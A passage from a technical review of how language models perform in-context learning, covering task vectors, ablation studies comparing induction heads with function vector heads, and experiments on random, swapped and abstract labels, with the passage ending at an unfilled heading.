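This measure, d, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. In the example it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. Computing d doesn't require correct labels. In tests of four kinds of vector, lower d went with higher accuracy, and most correlations had an absolute value above 0.6. This is expected when the full prompt is itself accurate. A low d also doesn't show that the vector works by the same mechanism as the full prompt, since different computations can produce the same probabilities.

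Kwon and colleagues also built a method designed to reduce d. From 256 unlabelled queries, they fitted a matrix that predicts how the demonstrations would change the final hidden state for any given query. Average accuracy on eight text classification benchmarks was:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| Function vector | 66.8% | 60.0% |
| Task vector | 70.8% | 69.4% |
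| Fitted matrix | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| 30 demonstrations | 82.7% | 83.0% |

The task vector recovers about two fifths of what the demonstrations add. The matrix recovers much more, but it computes a different vector for each query, so this is not evidence that one fixed vector is enough. The matrix also acts on the final hidden state, so it approximates the result of in-context learning instead of starting the computation that leads to it.

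Extraction may understate what a single vector can do. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors directly and found them more accurate than extracted ones and effective at any layer or position. The trained vectors show what later layers can do with a good vector, but the model may never produce such a vector from demonstrations.

Longer and more complex tasks seem to be difficult for task vectors because the information isn't all in one place. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 models with up to 32 demonstrations. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors improved with more demonstrations, roughly in step with few-shot accuracy. On the other two, counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three, the vectors recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy.

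When a prompt required several different operations in a row, the vector taken just before the answer supported only the first operation. Signals for the later operations appeared at the commas between answers. A classifier could identify the task from almost any position in the prompt after the first example, but inserting the states from most of those positions did not make the model perform the task.

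*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) reports the same limit on 3,096 varied tasks in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B. Task vectors worked for single-step changes, such as turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", but mostly failed on tasks with several steps. When asked to categorize a banana, a pen and a shark, Llama succeeded with demonstrations, but with a task vector it only listed the items in different orders.

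In another test, Llama had to extract a car's colour, city and model from an advertisement. The experimenters replaced its hidden state at each step with one from the previous example's answer. The state from just before the colour made Llama write the new car's colour, and the one from just before the city made it write the new city. Each part of the task had its own vector, which appeared just before Llama wrote that part of the answer.

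A single vector can thus account for most of the few-shot accuracy when the task takes one step and the answer is short, as in the experiments of Hendel and colleagues. It accounts for less than half of the benefit of demonstrations in text classification, and for very little in many multi-step tasks. These figures measure performance on demonstrated tasks, not how much a task vector contributes to the token-loss difference.

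## Induction heads and function vector heads compared by ablation

Inserting a function vector or a task vector shows what the vector can do, while ablation tests how much an intact model depends on the heads that supply it. Two ablation studies reached conflicting conclusions. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled the 1% of attention heads that behaved most like induction heads, and accuracy on abstract patterns fell by up to 31.6 percentage points. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector (FV) heads, which convey the demonstrated task. In their larger models, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the strongest FV heads were left intact.

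### Removing the strongest induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova studied two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They ranked the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers, to rule out differences that arose only because some layers matter more than others.

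The abstract tasks used meaningless labels. In one, the model had to answer "Foo" if a sequence of letters repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. Another task sorted pairs of words by category: "Foo" for a fruit and an animal, "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. If the query was "mango shark", the prompt could not include "mango monkey", so the model could not succeed by matching identical words. Some of the results for Llama-3-8B were:

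| Task | Intact model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 demonstrations | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs with two labels, 10 demonstrations | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs with four labels, 20 demonstrations | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

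InternLM2-20B lost less, at most 18.2 points when the top 1% of induction heads were removed. The effect also appeared on ordinary language tasks. Ten demonstrations helped Llama-3-8B judge whether a sentence is subjective, and removing the top 1% of induction heads cancelled 63.8% of that benefit, compared with 11.8% for random heads. But in hate speech detection, removing induction heads was not clearly more harmful than removing random ones.

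In a second experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only the attention pattern that fuzzy induction needs, in which each token attends to tokens that followed similar ones. Blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% from removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern usually hurt performance more than removing the heads.

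The block shows that these heads work through this attention pattern, but not that they copy what they find. It hides the demonstration labels from the heads at the final colon. FV heads also attend mainly to the demonstrated outputs, so the same block would disable a head that was collecting information about the task. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they did not test whether induction is the only mechanism involved.

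### Two scores for each head

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector (FV) heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score and an FV score. The induction score measures prefix matching on repeated random tokens. The FV score is the indirect effect that Todd and colleagues used to find FV heads.

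The strongest induction heads and the strongest FV heads were mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The lack of overlap is weak evidence in the smallest models. Pythia-70M, for example, has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. FV heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

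Yet the two scores are related. In most models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for FV score. So a typical FV head is more like an induction head than a random head is. But because most heads can score close to zero, a head at a high percentile may still have a low score.

### Ablation with exclusion

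This correlation makes an ordinary ablation hard to interpret, since a list of the top induction heads may include some that also convey the task. Suppose that five heads have the following effects, and that the effects add up:

| Head | Rank for induction | Rank for FV score | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | low | 1 point |
| B | 2 | 1 | 20 points |
| C | low | 2 | 15 points |
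| D | 3 | low | 1 point |
| E | low | 3 | 10 points |

Removing the top two induction heads, A and B, lowers performance by 21 points, but this may overstate the importance of induction because 20 of those points come from B, which is also the top function vector (FV) head. Ablation *with exclusion* spares B and removes the next induction head, D, instead. Removing A and D lowers performance by only 2 points. When ablating FV heads, the experimenter again spares B, this time because it is a top induction head, and removes C and E, which lowers performance by 25 points.

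Yin and Steinhardt applied this rule to real models. When they removed induction heads or FV heads, they kept the top 2% of the other type. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads. They computed FV scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

When heads belonging to both groups were included, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads but less than removing FV heads. As more heads were removed, the effects of removing induction heads and FV heads became more similar, but the two groups also overlapped more. When the shared heads were excluded, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the apparent effect of induction heads came from heads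 with both properties.

The comparison somewhat favors FV heads. Researchers identify them by their effect on few-shot answers and identify induction heads by where they attend in random text, so FV scores are bound to be better at predicting damage to few-shot answers. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it. However, the advantage does not explain why removing induction heads did so little harm. That result is more convincing because the exclusion protects only about 20 heads in Llama 2 7B, while the largest ablation removes about 205, which could include many with moderately high FV scores.

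Exclusion also cannot show whether head B's 20 points come from conveying the task, from matching and copying, or from both. It shows that heads with high induction scores and no strong FV score are not needed for few-shot accuracy, but it does not settle what role induction plays in the shared heads.

Removing induction heads and removing FV heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in Pythia-70M, but the gap between these effects widened with model size. Induction and FV scores do not explain the trend. Induction scores were similar across sizes, while FV scores followed no clear pattern and were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B and very low in Pythia-70M and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that FV heads are stronger in models whose individual heads are large relative to model size, but the evidence for this is preliminary.

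### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion on 10,000 ordinary texts and measured the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage by this measure than removing FV heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind did no more damage than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from that of Olsson and colleagues mainly because Olsson and colleagues used token-loss difference.

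An October 2026 study, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, gives a more detailed picture by measuring the damage at every token position. It compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

- an ordinary model with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters
- a *grown* model, which started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated four of its middle layers until it had 36
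- a *looped* model with 28 distinct layers, eight of which run twice

When 9% of heads were removed under the same exclusion rule, losing FV heads did more damage than losing induction heads early in a text, except in the first few tokens. The damage from losing FV heads then stayed roughly level, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with position, presumably because there was more earlier text to match. Losing induction heads eventually did more damage in the grown and looped models, but in the ordinary model FV heads remained more important even late in the text.

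FV heads can matter for predicting text and still have little effect on the token-loss difference, because removing heads shrinks that difference only if they become more useful as the context grows. If removing some heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, both predictions get worse but the difference doesn't change. If the removal instead adds 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the difference shrinks by 0.2. FV heads are closer to the first case and induction heads to the second.

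The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. With larger fractions of these heads removed, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot performance and more of their token-loss difference. Few-shot performance still depended more on function vector heads than on induction heads.

The grown model's greater reliance on induction heads can be traced to layer duplication, which copied heads that had formed early. Its 12 strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer network. Two of those four already matched prefixes before the first duplication, and they account for ten of the 12. In the looped model, strong induction heads reappear each time the shared layers run.

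Both models also seem to favour using the context over memorizing. In a separate test, small networks could classify handwritten characters either by comparing them with labelled examples in the prompt or by remembering each character's label from training. As they memorized the labels, ordinary 12-layer networks lost more of their ability to use the examples than grown and looped networks did. The language-model results come from one training run per design, but they suggest that the balance between induction heads and function vector heads depends on how a model gets its depth as well as on its size.

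### From induction heads to FV heads during training

Pythia's developers released versions of each model saved throughout training, and Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads at eight of these checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at about step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while FV scores rose slowly until the end of training.

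Some heads changed from induction heads to function vector (FV) heads during training. Many of the final FV heads had induction scores early in training that were as high as those of dedicated induction heads, and these scores fell as their FV scores rose. None of the final induction heads had begun as an FV head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. A model would learn the simpler operation first, build the more complex one from it, and rely on the simpler one less once the new one works better. The one-way change from induction heads to FV heads fits this idea, as do the later appearance and deeper location of FV heads. However, some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, so at least these heads did not develop this way.

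The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head would then keep doing induction, but its induction score would fall as its attention spread to other uses. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy, whereas under the conjecture such heads should matter less. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion rule spares only the top 2% of induction heads. An FV head at the 92nd percentile for induction counts as lacking a significant induction score, though it may still do some induction.

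Few-shot accuracy began to rise at the same time as induction head strength, well before the FV heads became strong. This suggests that induction contributed to the early gains. But Yin and Steinhardt removed heads only from fully trained models, so we can't tell from their ablations what produced those gains. They proposed suppressing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

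Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same context. These are the tokens that a literal induction head can predict, and they made up 31.7% of the training data. Ignoring them left much less training signal for copying. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so the result did not come from training on fewer tokens.

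FV heads nevertheless developed, and they remained causally important for tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt. Over 34 tasks with five demonstrations, average accuracy was:

| Demonstrations | Ordinary model | Model with copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| May share the query's answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Never share the query's answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ability appeared at about the same point in training in both models. This is good evidence against a strict form of the first conjecture, in which a model must first suddenly form many strong induction heads. A milder form is still possible, because some weaker prefix matching remained and may have been enough for the ability to start developing. Neither model was very capable. On antonym prompts such as "hot → cold, up → down, big →", the ordinary model scored 0.7% and the other 2.2%. The main comparison uses one training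 run of each kind, though two further pairs of runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

The token-loss difference was misleading for the model with copying suppressed, because it appeared to get worse during training although the model's ability to perform tasks was developing normally. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that literal copying could not predict, the two models were statistically indistinguishable and the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. The abrupt rise that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to reflect mainly the emergence of copying.

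The opposite intervention, extra training on copying, does not reliably help either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short sequences of repeated random tokens into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. The induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks like those of Todd and colleagues. Removing the top induction heads still reduced performance more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text. Because the comparison was with random heads, part of this effect could again come from removing heads that also convey tasks.

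### What remains in dispute

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier studies credited induction heads with in-context learning: those studies measured token-loss difference, used small models, or ignored the overlap between induction heads and FV heads. The first two do not apply to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. The third does apply, because Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude FV heads from the induction heads they ablated.

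Differences between the tasks may also contribute. In all of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer was one of a few labels and would normally have appeared among the ten or twenty demonstrations. A head that finds a similar case and copies its label can solve such a task, as the pattern-matching head of Olsson and colleagues seemed to do. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translation, require a word that is not in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model classified the sentiment of 64.6% of sentences correctly in the usual test, but only 2.7% when no demonstration carried the right label. Withholding the right label makes for a harsh test, but the drop suggests that much of the model's success in the usual test came from copying.

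Removing heads as a group has a further weakness. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined heads in three Pythia models that respond to the labels in the demonstrations, on tasks where the model must infer a rule about two numbers. Some of these heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, the effects on the log-odds of the right answer were:

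| Heads removed | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 supporting heads | −0.25 nats |
| 6 suppressing heads | +0.29 nats |
| All 14 | about 0 |

Removing only the suppressing heads raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. The model was already barely better than guessing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to tasks that models do well. Still, this shows that a group of heads can have almost no net effect even when its members have strong individual effects. The near-zero effect of removing induction heads could also be the result of opposing effects that cancel out. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

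There are other kinds of head besides these two, such as concept heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports another kind, found using a task in which every sum in the prompt is too large by one, so that 2 + 2 = 5. After 16 demonstrations, the intact model followed the altered rule 86% of the time. When the experimenters removed six heads, none of them FV heads, the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

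Heads that score high only on literal induction seem to matter little for few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters, which counts against the hypothesis that such heads produce most in-context learning. They matter much more for the improvement in prediction from early to late tokens. The remaining question is how much the heads that score high on both the induction and FV measures contribute. Repeating Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with induction heads ablated but the top FV heads spared would help to answer it.

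Even a clear result would apply only to literal induction, because both studies identified induction heads by their attention on random tokens. An FV head might get its information about the task by matching the query with similar demonstrations, which a test on random tokens would not detect. Evidence that FV heads matter more than induction heads is therefore not evidence against pattern completion in the broader sense.

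## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

The heads that convey a demonstrated task could serve two different abilities. If the model already knows the task from training, the demonstrations only have to show which task the prompt calls for. If the task is new, the model has to get the rule itself from them. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call identifying a known task *task recognition* and acquiring a new input-output rule *task learning*. In pure recognition, it makes no difference which output belongs to which input:

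> P(answer | query, pairs) = P(answer | query, inputs, outputs)

In task learning the pairing matters. Four prompts show the difference:

| Prompt | Recognition alone | Following the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| hot → cold, up → down, big → | small | small |
| hot → down, up → cold, big → | small | no consistent rule |
| wonderful → negative, awful → positive, delightful → | positive | negative |
| wonderful → foo, awful → bar, delightful → | foo or bar | foo |

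A model can complete the ordinary antonym prompt by recognising a known task or by learning a new one. Shuffling the outputs leaves only recognition, and GPT-J's average accuracy on Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts was still well above its accuracy without demonstrations. With swapped sentiment labels, recognition favours the usual labels and learning favours the swapped ones. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the model needs the example pairs, because its training doesn't indicate which word stands for praise.

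### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models need demonstrations with correct labels. The researchers gave six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations from classification and multiple-choice tasks, and drew each label at random from the task's own labels. Across 26 datasets, random labels usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

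Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences reduced it by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The demonstrations therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

Demonstrations with only wrong labels still worked better than no demonstrations. In three of four comparisons, they kept at least 92% of the benefit of correctly labelled demonstrations, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. Two of those three comparisons used MetaICL, a model with extra training on in-context tasks that seems to ignore almost entirely which label goes with which input. In a task with two labels, making every label wrong swaps them, so a model that had learned the demonstrated rule would have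 answered most queries incorrectly.

### Swapped and invented labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that some models do follow swapped labels. The researchers used six tasks with two labels each, gave 16 demonstrations per label, and swapped a growing share of the labels. They scored answers against the original labels, so an accuracy below 50% means that the model has adopted the swap. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels swapped to 22.5% with all swapped. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%, while smaller models often stayed above 50%.

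Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges with scale. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, only fell to the level of guessing when labels were swapped. Wei and colleagues count it as a "small" model because it behaves like one, which makes their conclusion partly circular. PaLM is a better test, since its three sizes share the same training data. Training on instructions also matters. The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell below guessing with swapped labels, though the smallest did 9.6 points better than the original model of the same size when the labels were "foo" and "bar".

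Pan and colleagues compared the two abilities on 16 classification datasets, using correct labels, random labels, and abstract labels such as numbers. They reassigned the abstract labels for every prompt, because even "0" is associated with "negative". With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same whatever the model's size or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The same GPT-3 model could not adopt swapped labels in Wei and colleagues' tests, so learning a meaningless label seems easier than reversing a familiar one.

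The two abilities can also compete. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both through pre-training and found that the stronger the competition, the worse the models were at in-context learning overall.

Later models still find swapped labels difficult, at least at moderate sizes:

- *Size.* *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again finds that larger models are more easily swayed by swapped labels, both with and without instruction tuning.
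- *Long prompts.* In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones, even with as many demonstrations as the experimenters could fit.
- *Reasoning tasks.* *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) had a model judge whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" exchanged. Prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning helped.

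Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot learn swapped labels from demonstrations. With eight demonstrations of movie-review sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with swapped ones, so about half its answers followed the swap, as they would by chance. But the prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicts the swapped demonstrations. The effect was also still growing as demonstrations were added. One swapped demonstration lowered accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the experiment does not show how the model would have answered with 32.

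Abstract labels are an imperfect test of learning because the input text remains readable. A model can recognize film reviews, guess that the task is about sentiment, and use the example pairs only to find out which label is which. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) therefore disguised the inputs by replacing some of the words with unrelated ones. In one version the replacements were consistent, so that "love" always became "today", and the text could be decoded. In the other, a word was replaced with a new random one each time it appeared, which made decoding impossible.

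With 20 demonstrations from Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% on the random version and 72.3% on the consistent one, a gap of 7.6 points. With 50, the gap was 10.1 points. Most other models and datasets showed smaller gaps, and the gap was no larger in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The model may have benefited from consistent replacement without working out the cipher. Fang and colleagues preferred demonstrations that contained the query's replaced words, so the model could find an earlier "today" and use its label.

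### What a copying head can and cannot produce

A fuzzy induction head could label "delightful" as "foo" by copying the label of the similar word "wonderful". It would also follow swapped labels. Matching and copying could therefore produce most of the results that count as evidence of task learning.

Results with random labels are much harder to explain by copying. With two labels, a copied one would be right only half the time, yet the models in Min and colleagues' experiments lost only a few points. Copying can supply the set of possible answers, but the model must use what it already knows to choose among them. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) discusses another finding that copying cannot explain. Agarwal and colleagues found that prompts listing problems without their solutions still improved performance.

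Models can learn to follow swapped labels without attention heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) finds this in state-space models, which summarize earlier text in a running state instead of attending back to it. Models with attention gained the most from extra demonstrations.

Copying sometimes overrides a correct answer that the model has already computed. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight animal descriptions, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose to 42% when one of the eight labels was not "cat".

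Liu then decoded the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B layer by layer. In the middle layers "dog" was ahead of "cat" in nearly every case, and the upper layers reversed this. In Pythia-1B, patching in the attention outputs of three layers from a run with correct labels restored 98% of the lost probability. So the model had the information it needed to answer correctly, but it gave the repeated label instead.

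The labels do not have to be identical. When Liu used five different nonsense words, the models gave those words together 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. A head that averages over all the demonstrated labels would spread its output this way, unlike one that copies a single matching label.

### Recognition as Bayesian inference

Xie and colleagues proposed that a model learns many tasks during pre-training and uses the demonstrations as evidence about which one applies. Its prediction is an average over tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the demonstrations:

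> P(answer | query, demonstrations) = Σₜ P(answer | query, t) · P(t | demonstrations)

By Bayes' rule, the weight of task t, called its posterior, is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihoods:

> P(t | demonstrations) ∝ P(t) · P(demonstration 1 | t) · P(demonstration 2 | t) · …

Suppose a model knows two tasks, "give the opposite" with a prior of 0.2 and "give a related word" with a prior of 0.8. A demonstration such as "hot → cold" has a likelihood of 0.5 under the first task and 0.05 under the second, since "cold" is only one of many related words. The posterior for "give the opposite" is then

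> after one demonstration: (0.2 · 0.5) / (0.2 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71

> after two demonstrations: (0.2 · 0.5²) / (0.2 · 0.5² + 0.8 · 0.05²) = 0.050 / 0.052 ≈ 0.96

If "small" has a probability of 0.9 as the opposite of "big" and 0.1 as a related word, the model's predicted probability of "small" rises from 0.26 without demonstrations to 0.67 after one and 0.87 after two.

Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of opposites by ten, so the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each time. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests this with artificial tasks that let the experimenters control how much each demonstration reveals. Evidence for the right task grew linearly with the number of demonstrations. In trained models, errors fell quickly as demonstrations were added, and fell faster when each one revealed more. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes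 that the demonstrations are separate pieces of evidence about a single task. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that all demonstrations share the query's task and that the separators between them almost reset the context.

The Bayesian account explains the effect of random labels well. The review texts and the words "positive" and "negative" point to sentiment classification. Incorrect labels are evidence that the two words have swapped meanings, but the correct labels offset that evidence. The model therefore favours the usual meanings, which have a higher prior probability. The explanation works only if the model allows for some mislabelled examples, since otherwise a single wrong label would rule out the right task.

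A language model should need more demonstrations to learn swapped labels, because a swap has a very low prior. If the swap starts at odds of one to a million and each demonstration multiplies the odds by ten, six demonstrations only make it as likely as the usual labelling. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a model of this kind to swapped labels for financial news. The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the language model's behaviour in cases not used for fitting. The language model needed many more demonstrations to adopt the swap than to adopt a persona.

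Liu argues that the nonsense labels contradict the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner should treat them as uninformative and fall back on "dog". But the labels are informative, because they are extremely unlikely if the task is to name the animal and much more likely if the task is to answer with a word from some arbitrary set, as the models did. Krishna Kumar cites a more direct objection from Falck and colleagues, who found that in-context learning violates consistency conditions that Bayesian predictions should satisfy.

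The account also makes the distinction between recognition and learning less clear. No amount of evidence can select a task with a prior of zero. But if the model's existing tasks include "sort texts by sentiment, using any two words as labels", then learning to use "foo" and "bar" as labels is just recognising one case of that task. Pan and colleagues write that their task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. Whether a task counts as new therefore depends on how general the model's existing tasks are.

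### Separate heads for the two abilities

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for each ability. They define recognition more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do, as identifying the set of possible labels. They count choosing the right label for the query as learning, even if the model already knew from training that a word in the query, such as "delightful", is positive.

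Their method uses the vectors that the model applies to its final state to compute each token's logit. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" span a plane, and each head gets two scores:

> recognition score = length of the head's output within the plane

> learning score = (push towards the right label − push towards the wrong one) / recognition score

With more than two labels, the numerator averages over the wrong labels. Suppose there are just two labels, whose vectors are perpendicular and of length one. A head that pushes by 3 towards each label has a recognition score of √18 ≈ 4.2 and a learning score of 0, because it pushes equally towards both. A head that pushes by 1 towards the right label and by −1 towards the wrong one has a recognition score of √2 ≈ 1.4 and a learning score of 2/√2 ≈ 1.4.

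Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of recognition heads or of learning heads in Llama3-8B, and tested the model on seven datasets with eight demonstrations. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that belonged to the label set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label, but often the wrong one. Recognition heads attended more to the demonstrated labels, and learning heads more to the query.

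Scrambling the letters of the demonstration texts made the learning heads almost irrelevant, as expected when there is no readable mapping to learn. Replacing the labels with arbitrary tokens made the recognition heads matter much less. This suggests that recognition heads are partly tied to the original label words and don't simply identify whatever labels a prompt contains, although they overlap more between datasets than learning heads do.

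Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads and task vectors are both part of task recognition. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition but around the middle for learning, and ablating them had much the same effect as ablating recognition heads. A vector built from recognition heads restored accuracy on prompts without demonstrations, while one built from learning heads helped less.

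The claim fits the definition for induction heads, since a head that copies demonstrated labels makes those labels more likely. But this does not show that induction heads identify tasks in the wider sense of "give the opposite". The claim is too broad for task vectors. Writing a short film review with a given sentiment, like giving antonyms, has no fixed set of answers, and on the review task the vector from learning heads worked better than the one from recognition heads.

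### When a model retrieves a task and when it estimates one

Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch know exactly which tasks it was trained on. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains with ten states each. A model can handle a new sequence in two ways. It can identify which stored chain produced the sequence and retrieve that chain's transition probabilities from its weights, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone.

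By cutting one connection at a time, they isolated four circuits:

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses how often one state follows another |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from the context | Predicts the overall frequencies | Statistical induction head |
| Retrieves a stored chain | Identifies the chain from its frequencies | *Task recognition head* |

In the task recognition head, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, the second layer's attention averages these vectors over the sequence, and the final MLP combines the average with the current state to predict the next state. The average acts as a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues replaced it with the average from a sequence produced by another chain, the model predicted according to that chain.

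Simple classifiers could read the posterior over stored chains from this vector better than they could read the transition frequencies. The circuit thus seems to carry out the Bayesian calculation, and averaging is a natural way to do it, because the logarithm of a chain's posterior is a sum with one term for each transition:

> ln P(chain | sequence) = ln P(chain) + Σᵢ ln P(stateᵢ | stateᵢ₋₁, chain) + constant

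Which method a model uses depends on the number of chains in its training data and on how long it trains:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the model learns to retrieve and never forms an induction head.
- Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it first learns to estimate from the context, then switches to retrieval if training continues for long enough.
- Above about 7,000 chains, it keeps estimating.

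The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops first. When the experimenters slowed the growth of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorization by telling the model which chain it was seeing, it rose about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to be a limit on how many chains the final MLP can decode. Its value is an extrapolation, and a second method gives about 5,000. Both numbers are specific to this small model, but the trade-off behind them is more general. Retrieval needs less context than estimation on a known task but fails on a new one, while estimation works on both.

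These circuits do not fit the labels that Yang and colleagues gave to similar components. Here the induction head is the part that learns a new task from the prompt, but a task vector can do so too. In a simplified model without an induction head, the vector allowed near-optimal predictions for new chains if it could hold all 100 transition probabilities and the training data were varied enough. Finding an induction head or a task vector in a network therefore does not show whether the network is recognising a task or learning it.

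### Predicting well without stating the rule

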